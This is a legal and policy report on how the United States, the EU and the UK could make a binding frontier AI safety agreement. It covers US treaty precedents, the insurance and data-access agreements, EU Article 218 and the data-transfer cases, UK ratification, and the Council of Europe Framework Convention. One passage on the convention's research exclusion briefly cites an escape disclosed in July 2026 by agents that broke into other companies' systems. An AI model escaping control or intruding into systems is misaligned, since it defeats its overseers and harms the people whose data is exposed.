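
### When an agreement becomes law inside the country

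The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", but American courts apply a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it was written to operate without further legislation. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows the effect of this rule. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. A treaty required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they had not done so. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts must reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President Bush instructed state courts to comply.

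The Supreme Court decided, by six votes to three, that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas. In the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise of future action by governments, not an order to judges. The majority also held that the president could not turn that promise into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the United States remained in breach.

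A clause such as "each Party shall require developers to test their models" would almost certainly be a promise to legislate. No American court would enforce it against OpenAI until Congress passed a statute. The drafters could instead impose the duty on developers directly, but the Senate often declares treaties non-self-executing when it approves them, which means courts cannot enforce them without a statute. Criminal penalties and new spending need a statute in any case. An Article II treaty on frontier AI would therefore probably need approval from two thirds of the Senate and then an implementing statute passed by both houses.

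Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a law that carries out a treaty can cover a subject that Congress might not otherwise have been able to regulate. Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds in 1913, but two lower federal courts held that the subject belonged to the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued the federal game warden, Ray Holland, and lost in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two.

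*Holland* is still precedent, though with less support. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used the statute that implements the chemical weapons treaty against a woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. The Court read the statute as not covering her conduct, so it did not have to reconsider *Holland*, but three justices wanted to narrow the treaty power.

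Congress would hardly need *Holland* to implement a frontier AI treaty, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and developers sell their models across the country and abroad. The Bill of Rights is a more serious limit, because a treaty cannot override it. A company could argue that a duty to publish risk assessments violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, whichever route the president had used.

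*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) went further in the president's favour. California had ordered insurers operating there to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle claims, and had promised to try to persuade the states to respect the arrangement. Although the agreement contained no clause displacing state law, the Court struck down California's statute by five votes to four because it obstructed the president's policy of settling the claims through cooperation.

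### A conflict with California's law

California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The three parties might agree that developers should send certain findings about dangerous capabilities to the public testing bodies in confidence and publish nothing about them for 90 days. If California insisted that those findings be published at release, developers could not comply with both rules.

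If Congress passed a statute to carry out the agreement, federal law would prevail over California's rule wherever a company could not obey both. A self-executing treaty would have the same effect. If the Senate approved a treaty that was not self-executing and Congress did nothing more, *Medellín* suggests that California could keep enforcing its rule, which would put the United States in breach.

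The hardest case is an agreement made on the president's own powers. California would have the better argument if such an agreement conflicted with its AI law, although *Garamendi* looks like a close match because it also set a Californian disclosure law against an executive agreement with a European government. In *Medellín* the Court described its decisions on claims settlement as covering a "narrow set of circumstances", backed by a very long practice that Congress had accepted. Presidents have settled foreign claims since 1799 but have no comparable history of regulating software. Congress has also shown some reluctance to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

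Direct conflicts between state laws and the agreement may be rare, however. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, California, New York and Illinois share core priorities with international approaches, above all the duty to write and publish a safety framework. If the agreement set only minimum standards, California could demand more without contradicting it. A conflict would arise mainly if the parties promised developers a single set of rules, which is what developers most want from a treaty.

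### The insurance agreements

Congress has already created a procedure for overriding state insurance law through agreements with the EU and the UK. States have long regulated insurance, and Congress confirmed their role in 1945, as senators recalled at a Senate hearing on the EU agreement. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies, found it awkward to do business across the Atlantic. Many states required European reinsurers to deposit collateral in the United States against future claims, and some European countries required American reinsurers to open a local office.

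The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, lets the Treasury and the US Trade Representative jointly negotiate a "covered agreement" on insurance rules. The power is narrow because an agreement must give insurance customers protection "substantially equivalent" to what they have under state regulation, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Covered Agreements* page.

The two agencies notified Congress on 20 November 2015 that they intended to negotiate with the EU, according to the Treasury's *U.S.–EU Covered Agreement Fact Sheet* (2017), and they had to consult Congress about the talks. On 13 January 2017 they submitted the final text to four congressional committees. The law then required a wait of 90 calendar days, starting on a day when both houses were in session, according to the official notice in InsuranceNewsNet's *Treasury, Trade Representative Note Bilateral Agreement With European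 Union*. Congress did not have to vote on the agreement and could stop it only by passing an ordinary law, as JD Supra's *US-EU Covered Agreement* explains. The president could have vetoed that law.

The Obama administration submitted the text a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration signed it in September 2017. So an agreement that Congress had authorised survived a change of party in the White House. The United States made a matching agreement with Britain in December 2018, so that the same terms would apply after Brexit.

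Most states had rejected the EU agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected International Insurance Issues*, but they still had to drop their collateral rules for EU and British reinsurers with at least $250 million of their own funds and adequate solvency. The state regulators' association, NAIC, rewrote its model law and warned states to adopt the changes before 1 September 2022 or risk federal preemption. All fifty states amended their statutes, so the Federal Insurance Office, the Treasury body that can preempt state law, did not have to do so.

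That power applies only if the state rule is both inconsistent with the agreement and less favourable to a foreign insurer than to an American one. Even then, the office cannot override a rule that governs "any insurer's rates, premiums, underwriting, or sales practices", according to the Congressional Research Service's *What is the Proposed U.S.-EU Insurance Covered Agreement?*

This test would achieve very little in an AI statute. California's frontier law treats French and American developers the same, so it would survive even if it conflicted badly with the agreement. The insurance agreements remove burdens from foreign companies, whereas a safety agreement would mainly place duties on American ones. The insurance agreements were also slow, with nearly seven years between the notice to Congress and the states' deadline, while a frontier model can be obsolete within a year.

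### The data-access agreement with Britain

The CLOUD Act of 2018 gave the executive a similar power over electronic evidence. American law had generally prevented companies such as Google from handing the contents of messages directly to foreign police, who had to ask the US government for help and often waited months. The Act lets the executive lift this bar through an agreement with a foreign government. The attorney general, with the secretary of state's consent, must first certify that the partner's law protects privacy and civil liberties well enough. Congress then has 180 days to pass a resolution of disapproval under accelerated procedures. The United States and Britain signed their agreement in October 2019, and it took effect three years later.

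British police can now send an order directly to an American company, and American police can do the same in Britain. Each order is binding under the law of the country that issues it, and the other country agrees not to block compliance. A frontier AI agreement could work the same way. If the UK passed a law giving UK AISI a right to test models on the British market, the United States could promise that neither export controls nor secrecy rules would stop an American developer from complying. Congress would be agreeing to much less than if it imposed new duties on American companies. But the UK would have to pass its law first and risk developers withdrawing their models.

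### What a statute for frontier AI would need

No bill now in Congress would authorise a binding agreement on frontier AI safety. The following terms are an inference from the insurance and data-access laws:

1. The secretaries of commerce and state may conclude agreements on frontier AI safety with the EU, the UK and other governments that meet stated criteria.
2. An agreement must protect the public at least as well as American federal law does.
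3. The secretaries notify named committees before talks begin, submit the final text and wait 90 days.
4. The Commerce Department issues regulations that apply the agreed tests and reports to developers, within limits set by Congress, and can fine those that disobey.
5. Developers may give a partner's testing body access to a model despite export controls, under agreed security conditions.
6. A state rule gives way if a developer cannot obey both it and the agreement. States have one year to amend their laws, and their general laws on matters such as fraud and privacy are untouched.

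The limits in the fourth term matter constitutionally because Congress may let an agency fill in details only if it supplies a principle to guide the agency's choices. A statute that obliged American companies to follow whatever three governments might later agree would invite a lawsuit. The second term requires a domestic standard for comparison. The insurance negotiators could measure their text against decades of state regulation, but there is no federal law on frontier safety. Congress would need to pass domestic rules first or include them in the same bill.

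The leading candidate for those rules is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license independent assessors. It would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which would remove many possible conflicts between California law and a treaty. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty state regimes.

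The bill does not mention international agreements, and two of its clauses could obstruct one. The first lets the under secretary raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, so the United States could not accept a lower threshold in a treaty unless Congress passed another Act. The second makes the bill's emergency procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a treaty required a party to suspend a model on that ground, the government could do so only where the bill's conditions were met. However, developers would have to explain how their frameworks incorporate widely accepted international methods, and the under secretary could use the minimum requirements to introduce tests that the three parties had agreed on.

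An earlier draft by the same two members did have a title on international cooperation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a Senate bill by the Republican Todd Young, among the draft's components. The bill, which is still before Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to seek "alliances or coalitions" with like-minded governments on technical standards for AI. It would exclude China until the US Trade Representative finds that China has kept its World Trade Organization commitments. But its section on coalitions grants no power to make binding agreements or override state law, and it favours standards led by the private sector.

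Other proposals would impose stricter rules at home but would not supply the missing power abroad. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, an institute that campaigns against superintelligence, lists international coordination among the points that need more development in Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on evaluating AI risks.

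A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until federal rules exist and require approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar called for international agreements like those of the Cold War.

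All these bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law in the next four weeks. If they lapse, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them and could add a clause authorising agreements with allies.

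## How the European Union and the United Kingdom can bind themselves

The EU already has a law on frontier AI developers, while the US Congress has yet to pass one, and the British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote in Parliament. But EU institutions and member states can dispute who has the power to make an agreement, and judges may settle the dispute after the text is final. The UK also has no statute that would let it carry out a frontier AI treaty.

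### The steps in Article 218

The EU makes most of its international agreements under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of its two founding treaties. The European Commission recommends negotiations to the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. The Council authorises the negotiations and can instruct the negotiators. Once the Commission has negotiated a text, the Council authorises its signing and may let the agreement apply provisionally.

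The European Parliament then votes on whether to consent to the agreement, but cannot amend the text. Its consent is required when an agreement covers a field in which Parliament and the Council legislate together, as they did for the AI Act. Finally, the Council "concludes" the agreement, meaning it decides internally that the EU will be bound, and the EU deposits its ratification.

The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government cannot veto an agreement. Parliament is less predictable. In 2010 it rejected an agreement giving American investigators access to European bank-transfer data, then approved a revised version five months later. In 2012 it voted 478 to 39 against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the Obama administration had defended as within the president's powers.

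The Framework Convention, whose text came from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, took the EU through every step:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 August 2022 | The Commission recommends negotiations |
| 21 November 2022 | The Council authorises them |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe adopts the text |
| 28 August 2024 | The Council of the EU authorises signature |
| 5 September 2024 | The EU signs |
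| 3 June 2025 | The Commission proposes conclusion |
| 11 March 2026 | Parliament consents |
| 21 April 2026 | The Council concludes the convention |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |

No government voted against signing the convention, though three abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

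The process took three years and nine months, including 20 months between signature and ratification. On the same schedule, a frontier AI treaty signed in September 2027 would bind the EU in May 2029. But the law did not require most of that delay. The EU planned to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws, yet the Commission took nine months after signature to propose concluding it. Article 218 lets Parliament and the Council agree a deadline for Parliament's consent in urgent cases. In 2016 the EU ratified the Paris climate agreement less than four months after the Commission proposed doing so.

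Article 218 also allows later changes to be approved more quickly. If a treaty allows a simplified procedure for amending its technical annexes, the Council can authorise the Commission in advance to accept amendments, so Parliament would not have to vote each time the parties revised a test.

### When member states must ratify too

The EU can join some agreements alone, and lawyers call these "EU-only". Others are "mixed", so the member states join as well, and each ratifies under its own constitution, which can add years to the process.

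The main rule is that once the EU has common rules on a subject, its member states may not make agreements with outsiders that affect those rules. The Court of Justice established this in 1971, in a case about lorry drivers. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had adopted a regulation on drivers' working hours in 1969. Its six member states were also negotiating a wider European agreement on the subject, known as ERTA, and the Commission sued the Council for letting them do so. The Court ruled against the Commission anyway, because the talks were too far advanced to start again.

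The ERTA doctrine prevents conflicts between a member state's international commitments and EU law. For example, if France promised the United States that American developers could skip an incident report that the AI Act requires, France would have to break either the promise or the Act. The founding treaties now give the EU exclusive power to conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Citing later judgments, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) adds that this power covers agreements in an area that EU law already regulates "to a large extent".

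The Commission applied this test to the Framework Convention and found that the convention overlapped heavily with the AI Act. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the EU agreed and concluded that only the EU should join. Portugal had objected in 2024 that the EU and its member states still shared power over part of the subject, especially matters that the AI Act leaves out.

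An agreement on testing frontier models and reporting incidents would probably pass the test more easily. The AI Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a treaty clause on models that a company uses only internally could go beyond it. One such clause would probably not make the whole agreement mixed. But the Council has left the question open, stating in its decision that the division of powers in any future AI agreement must depend on that agreement's features.

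Where the EU and its member states share power, the Council can choose to let the EU exercise it alone, so that the member states do not have to ratify. Governments often prefer a mixed agreement, which the member states also join, because it gives them a seat and a national vote. This can cause long delays, as it did with the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The Belgian region of Wallonia held up its signature in October 2016, and about ten member states had still not ratified it in 2025, although most of it has applied provisionally since 2017.

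Negotiators have since split agreements by whether they need national ratification. The EU signed two with Singapore in October 2018. The trade agreement, which needed only the EU's approval, took effect in November 2019, while the investment agreement was still waiting for national ratifications in 2025. A frontier AI deal could likewise put tests and incident reports in an EU-only treaty and any duties that need national consent in a second one.

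Voting rights could still cause trouble. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state, in the Conference of the Parties, which oversees the Framework Convention. If it does not get them, the Commission is to propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. France insisted on that fallback when it agreed to the EU signing the convention. In a treaty with the United States and the UK, 27 votes out of 29 would let the EU outvote the other two on every decision, which neither would accept. The simplest solution is to require all three parties to agree on any decision that binds them.

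### Why national security stays with the member states

Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Intelligence work and defence involve secrets that governments share only with partners they trust, and few governments would let a majority in Brussels decide how to use those secrets. The AI Act therefore exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The Council also told the Commission not to discuss such uses at the Framework Convention's meetings.

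This is awkward for frontier AI because some of the most important tests concern weapons and cyberattacks and may draw on classified information. The Commission could promise that developers will test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, but not that French or German intelligence services will share what they know about such weapons. Those services could make their own arrangements with Britain and the United States.

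The national security exception does not cover every measure taken for security reasons. In 2020, in a case about laws that made telecoms companies keep or hand over customers' data for the security services, the Court of Justice held that governments could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security when they put duties on private companies. A duty on OpenAI or the French developer Mistral to test a commercial model would probably remain a matter for the EU, even if its main purpose was to prevent attacks.

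### How the Court of Justice can stop an agreement

Before the EU concludes an agreement, any member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the negotiators amend it or the member states revise the treaties. In 2014 the Court rejected a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, even though the founding treaties require the EU to join. In 2017, at the European Parliament's request, it rejected an agreement to send Canada data on airline passengers, and the two sides did not sign a replacement until 2024.

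The Court can also annul the Council's decision after the EU has concluded an agreement. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States demanded passenger data from European airlines, and the EU agreed to supply it in 2004. Parliament sued, and in 2006 the Court annulled the Council's decision because the Council had used its power to regulate the internal market to approve transfers whose purpose was public security and law enforcement. The agreement still bound the EU under international law for 90 days after notice of termination, so the Court delayed part of the ruling's effect while the governments arranged a replacement.

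The EU used its internal-market power, now in Article 114, for most of the AI Act and for the Framework Convention. Rules on testing commercial models fit that power well because they govern what companies may sell across Europe. A treaty that mainly organised cooperation between security agencies would be open to the same challenge as the passenger agreement. The governments could resolve this legal doubt by asking the Court before concluding the treaty, but an answer might take more than a year.

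### What the data-transfer cases teach

EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to a country that does not protect it about as well as the EU does. The Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate. These decisions are EU acts, not treaties, but the Commission has based three of them on assurances it negotiated with the United States. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two of the three.

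The first decision, Safe Harbour, dates from 2000 and relied on American companies certifying their own compliance. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers from Ireland, and the Court annulled Safe Harbour in 2015. The Commission's second attempt, Privacy Shield, added an official at the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled Privacy Shield in 2020, partly because the official was not independent of the executive and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that in both cases American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards on privacy and redress.

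The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, depends on an executive order by President Biden that limited surveillance and led to a Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision approving the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval. He lost on 3 September 2025. The judges held that review after collection was enough and that the review court could provide it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. They assessed American law as it stood in 2023, when the Commission made its decision.

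Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025 and was still waiting for a ruling in mid-November 2026. While the appeal was pending, on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upholding the president's removal without cause of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The EU had relied on the FTC as an independent enforcer. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and points out that the president can change the executive order at any time.

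The body that represents Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that officials on both sides insist the framework remains sound. They argue that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises and that the ruling does not affect safeguards against surveillance. More than 3,700 organisations use the framework. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge.

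An AI agreement could repeat this pattern. The Commission might promise to accept CAISI's test results in place of those the AI Act would otherwise require. No statute guarantees CAISI's independence, so a later president could weaken it without asking Congress. A European competitor or campaign group might then find a way to challenge the Commission's decision in court.

The comparison has limits. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly requires an independent authority to oversee data protection but has no similar requirement for AI testing, so judges would probably give the Commission more freedom. Weak arrangements can also be useful for years, as Safe Harbour was for fifteen. Even so, the EU would be wise to seek an American statute before giving up any of its own tests, and it could reserve the right to resume them if CAISI lost its powers.

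### What an outside tribunal could decide

The treaty might create a tribunal to settle disputes among the parties. The Court of Justice protects its role as the final interpreter of EU law, but in Opinion 1/17 (2019) it accepted an investment tribunal in the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

The Court approved the tribunal because the tribunal would interpret only the trade agreement. It could take account of EU law as a fact, but its reading of that law would not bind EU courts, and it could not annul an EU measure. The Court also relied on safeguards that kept the tribunal from questioning the level of public protection that EU institutions had chosen democratically.

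A tribunal for frontier AI could therefore decide whether the EU had honoured a promise in the treaty, but it could not give a binding interpretation of the AI Act. If the treaty borrowed terms such as "systemic risk" from the Act, the tribunal might find it hard to avoid interpreting the Act. Under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU, arbitrators must refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The United States would be unlikely to accept a tribunal that had to follow an EU court's rulings. The drafters would do better to define the terms in the treaty and state that those definitions do not interpret any party's domestic law.

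### How the United Kingdom makes treaties

In the UK, ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch personally. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament its formal role. Before ratifying most treaties, the government must put the text before Parliament with an explanation and wait 21 days, counting only those when both Houses sit. That normally takes at least five weeks and can take much longer if there is a recess.

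If neither House votes against ratification in that time, the government can go ahead. If the House of Commons objects, the government can explain why it still wants to ratify, which starts another 21-day period. The Commons can object again each time and so delay a treaty indefinitely, but it did not use this power in the Act's first fifteen years. The House of Lords cannot block ratification alone. In January 2024 the Lords voted that the government should not yet ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda, but the government ratified the treaty that April.

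The Act does not guarantee a debate, and it lets ministers skip the procedure in exceptional cases. It also does not cover non-binding instruments, so if the proposed Manchester Compact were a political commitment, Parliament would have no statutory right to see it before ministers accepted it.

But ratification alone would give UK AISI no power over developers. British courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law, because otherwise ministers could use treaties to legislate without Parliament. The courts apply this rule strictly. When the International Tin Council, an organisation that governments had set up by treaty, could not pay its debts in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the creditors could not rely on the treaty because Parliament had not incorporated it.

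If the UK ratified a treaty requiring pre-release tests but passed no statute to implement it, a developer could refuse to give UK AISI access without breaking British law, while the UK would be breaking the treaty. Governments therefore usually get the necessary legislation passed before they ratify.

### The missing AI bill

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models but never produced a bill to impose them. A witness told a committee of the UK Parliament that the government had described its target as "tomorrow's models, not today's". By December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but ruled out the bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

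Pressure for legislation returned in 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated bill and a new regulator. The committee, which includes members of both Houses of Parliament, wants prior approval for some high-risk uses, bans on others and duties throughout the supply chain. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop dangerous ones.

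The committee's proposal covers much besides frontier safety, including discrimination, privacy and automated decisions about individuals. A bill that broad would take longer to write and attract more opponents. A treaty would need only a small part of the proposal, chiefly the power to obtain models and test results from a few developers and to punish those that refuse.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, resisted the pressure, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the computing infrastructure and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks this overstates the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those who infringe copyright mainly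 risk being sued by its owners. Copyright law also would not require an American company to show its test results to UK AISI.

In its reply to the committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that common international principles should come before a dedicated bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for such a bill. Burnham pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, as a way to add some requirements, but accepted that it does not fully deal with AI.

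### Should international principles come first?

Britain has reason to fear acting alone. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that Britain's influence depends heavily on UK AISI's expertise and early access to models. Developers can withhold that access, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. If Britain imposed demanding tests that no other country required, a company might delay its British release or offer less informal help. Joint rules would reduce that risk, because a developer could no longer avoid them by leaving the British market.

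Waiting could also save developers from changing their procedures twice, which they would have to do if Parliament wrote detailed rules in 2027 and then had to align them with an agreement in 2028. Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, the EU and China, and a government with no fixed rules of its own may find it easier to propose a compromise.

However, the agreement Britain is waiting for may come late or be too vague to put into law. The government is aiming to reach it at the G20 summit in November 2027. If ministers began drafting a bill only then, Parliament might not pass it before the general election due by August 2029. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would resist attempts to rein in advanced AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Making British legislation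 depend on international agreement would in practice give the United States a veto over it.

The government's own evidence suggests that delay is risky. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to MPs, Burnham quoted a warning from UK AISI that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the 2027 summit.

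As of September, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory requirements before release, according to Wingate (2026) in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Ministers may have had good reasons to prefer their own initiative, but not signing makes it harder to argue that international agreement is the priority.

The EU, by contrast, passed the AI Act first, which gave it both the power to join the Framework Convention alone and the means to carry it out. Britain could gain some of the same advantage without copying the Act. The case for waiting is strongest for detailed standards, which the three governments would want to agree together, and much weaker for the basic powers that any serious agreement would require.

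Parliament could pass a short bill now that gave UK AISI a right to examine frontier models and obtain safety information, with penalties for refusal. Ministers could add the agreed tests later through regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses. In 2020, Parliament gave ministers a similar, time-limited power to implement treaties on cross-border civil disputes by regulation. Some developers might still object to compulsory access, which is part of the risk that ministers fear, but UK AISI would have a legal right to examine models that companies chose not to share.

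## The artificial intelligence treaty that all three have signed

The Framework Convention deals with AI only where it affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are the Council of Europe's traditional concerns and appear in the treaty's full title. The three governments would not need a new treaty if the Convention already contained a safety standard for frontier AI, or if one could easily be added.

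An expert committee set out possible elements of a treaty in December 2021, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, then ordered a draft. The negotiations took roughly two years, according to the Berlin research institute GPPi. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other countries. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the eleven, which include the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Representatives of industry and civil society, 68 in all, attended as observers, according to the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). That report is a non-binding guide to the drafters' intentions.

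### The compromise over private companies

The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover companies. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had asked for a treaty addressed to "all stakeholders". In January 2024 the news site Euractiv reported that the European Commission wanted companies covered, while the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Japan, wanted each state to decide for itself.

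Article 3 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) gives each side part of what it wanted. A party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles and duties to them or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

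"Other appropriate measures" can require very little. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that a party does not necessarily have to legislate and may rely on voluntary measures. It says that governments choosing this option are expected to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

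By June 2026 three signatories had chosen how to treat companies under the treaty. Norway and the EU took the stricter option of applying the treaty's principles and duties to companies, which the EU will do through the AI Act. Ukraine will take other measures. The EU's declaration, which appears in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available there or use them there.

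The EU therefore promised its partners little beyond what it had already enacted. Once the treaty is in force, its partners could complain if the EU repealed the AI Act's duties on companies without replacing them. But the declaration does not commit the EU to the Act's current wording, so the EU could still weaken a particular duty on frontier developers.

### What the treaty excludes

A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law. The drafters intended this exemption to apply regardless of who carries out the activity, so a developer working for an intelligence agency could fall outside the treaty. If a model has both security and civilian uses, the treaty still covers the civilian ones. The treaty excludes national defence altogether, in words taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

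The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a serious gap for frontier safety, because a model can be stolen or escape control before its release. The exception for harmful testing might cover an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, since agents that break into other companies' systems can expose personal data. It would be harder to apply to a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it on its own computers without incident.

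### The duties on risk

Article 16 comes closest to a safety rule. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and likely the harm is and continue throughout a system's life. They must include monitoring and written records and, "where appropriate", require tests before a system's first use and after any significant change. The drafters add that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system.

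Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A government could read Article 16 as covering the worst frontier risks, since a pathogen made with a model's help would threaten the right to life. The preamble also encourages parties to consider wider risks, including those to human health. But another government could decide that its criminal law and a voluntary testing programme were enough, and its partners would have little basis in the text for objecting.

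### The weak follow-up

The Council of Europe's secretary general calls a meeting of the Conference of the Parties "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks for one. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Each party must report on its own performance within two years of joining and periodically after that.

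Each party must have at least one domestic oversight body that works independently and has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". The drafters accept that this body may sit inside a government department. UK AISI and CAISI have the expertise but lack the powers, so their governments might name other regulators.

If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. No court has automatic jurisdiction, and the Conference has no inspectors. A party can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after about three months.

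Article 25 is more promising. It requires parties to exchange relevant information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law "as appropriate", including risks that have arisen in research. The general exclusion for research does not limit this duty. The three governments could use the article to warn one another about dangerous findings before a model goes on sale, but not to make a developer disclose those findings.

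### Who has signed and who has ratified

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only the EU had ratified the treaty by then, a month earlier. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications had to come from members.

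EU countries make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, but they have agreed that only the EU should join. The three ratifications the treaty needs from member states must therefore come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 February 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 June.

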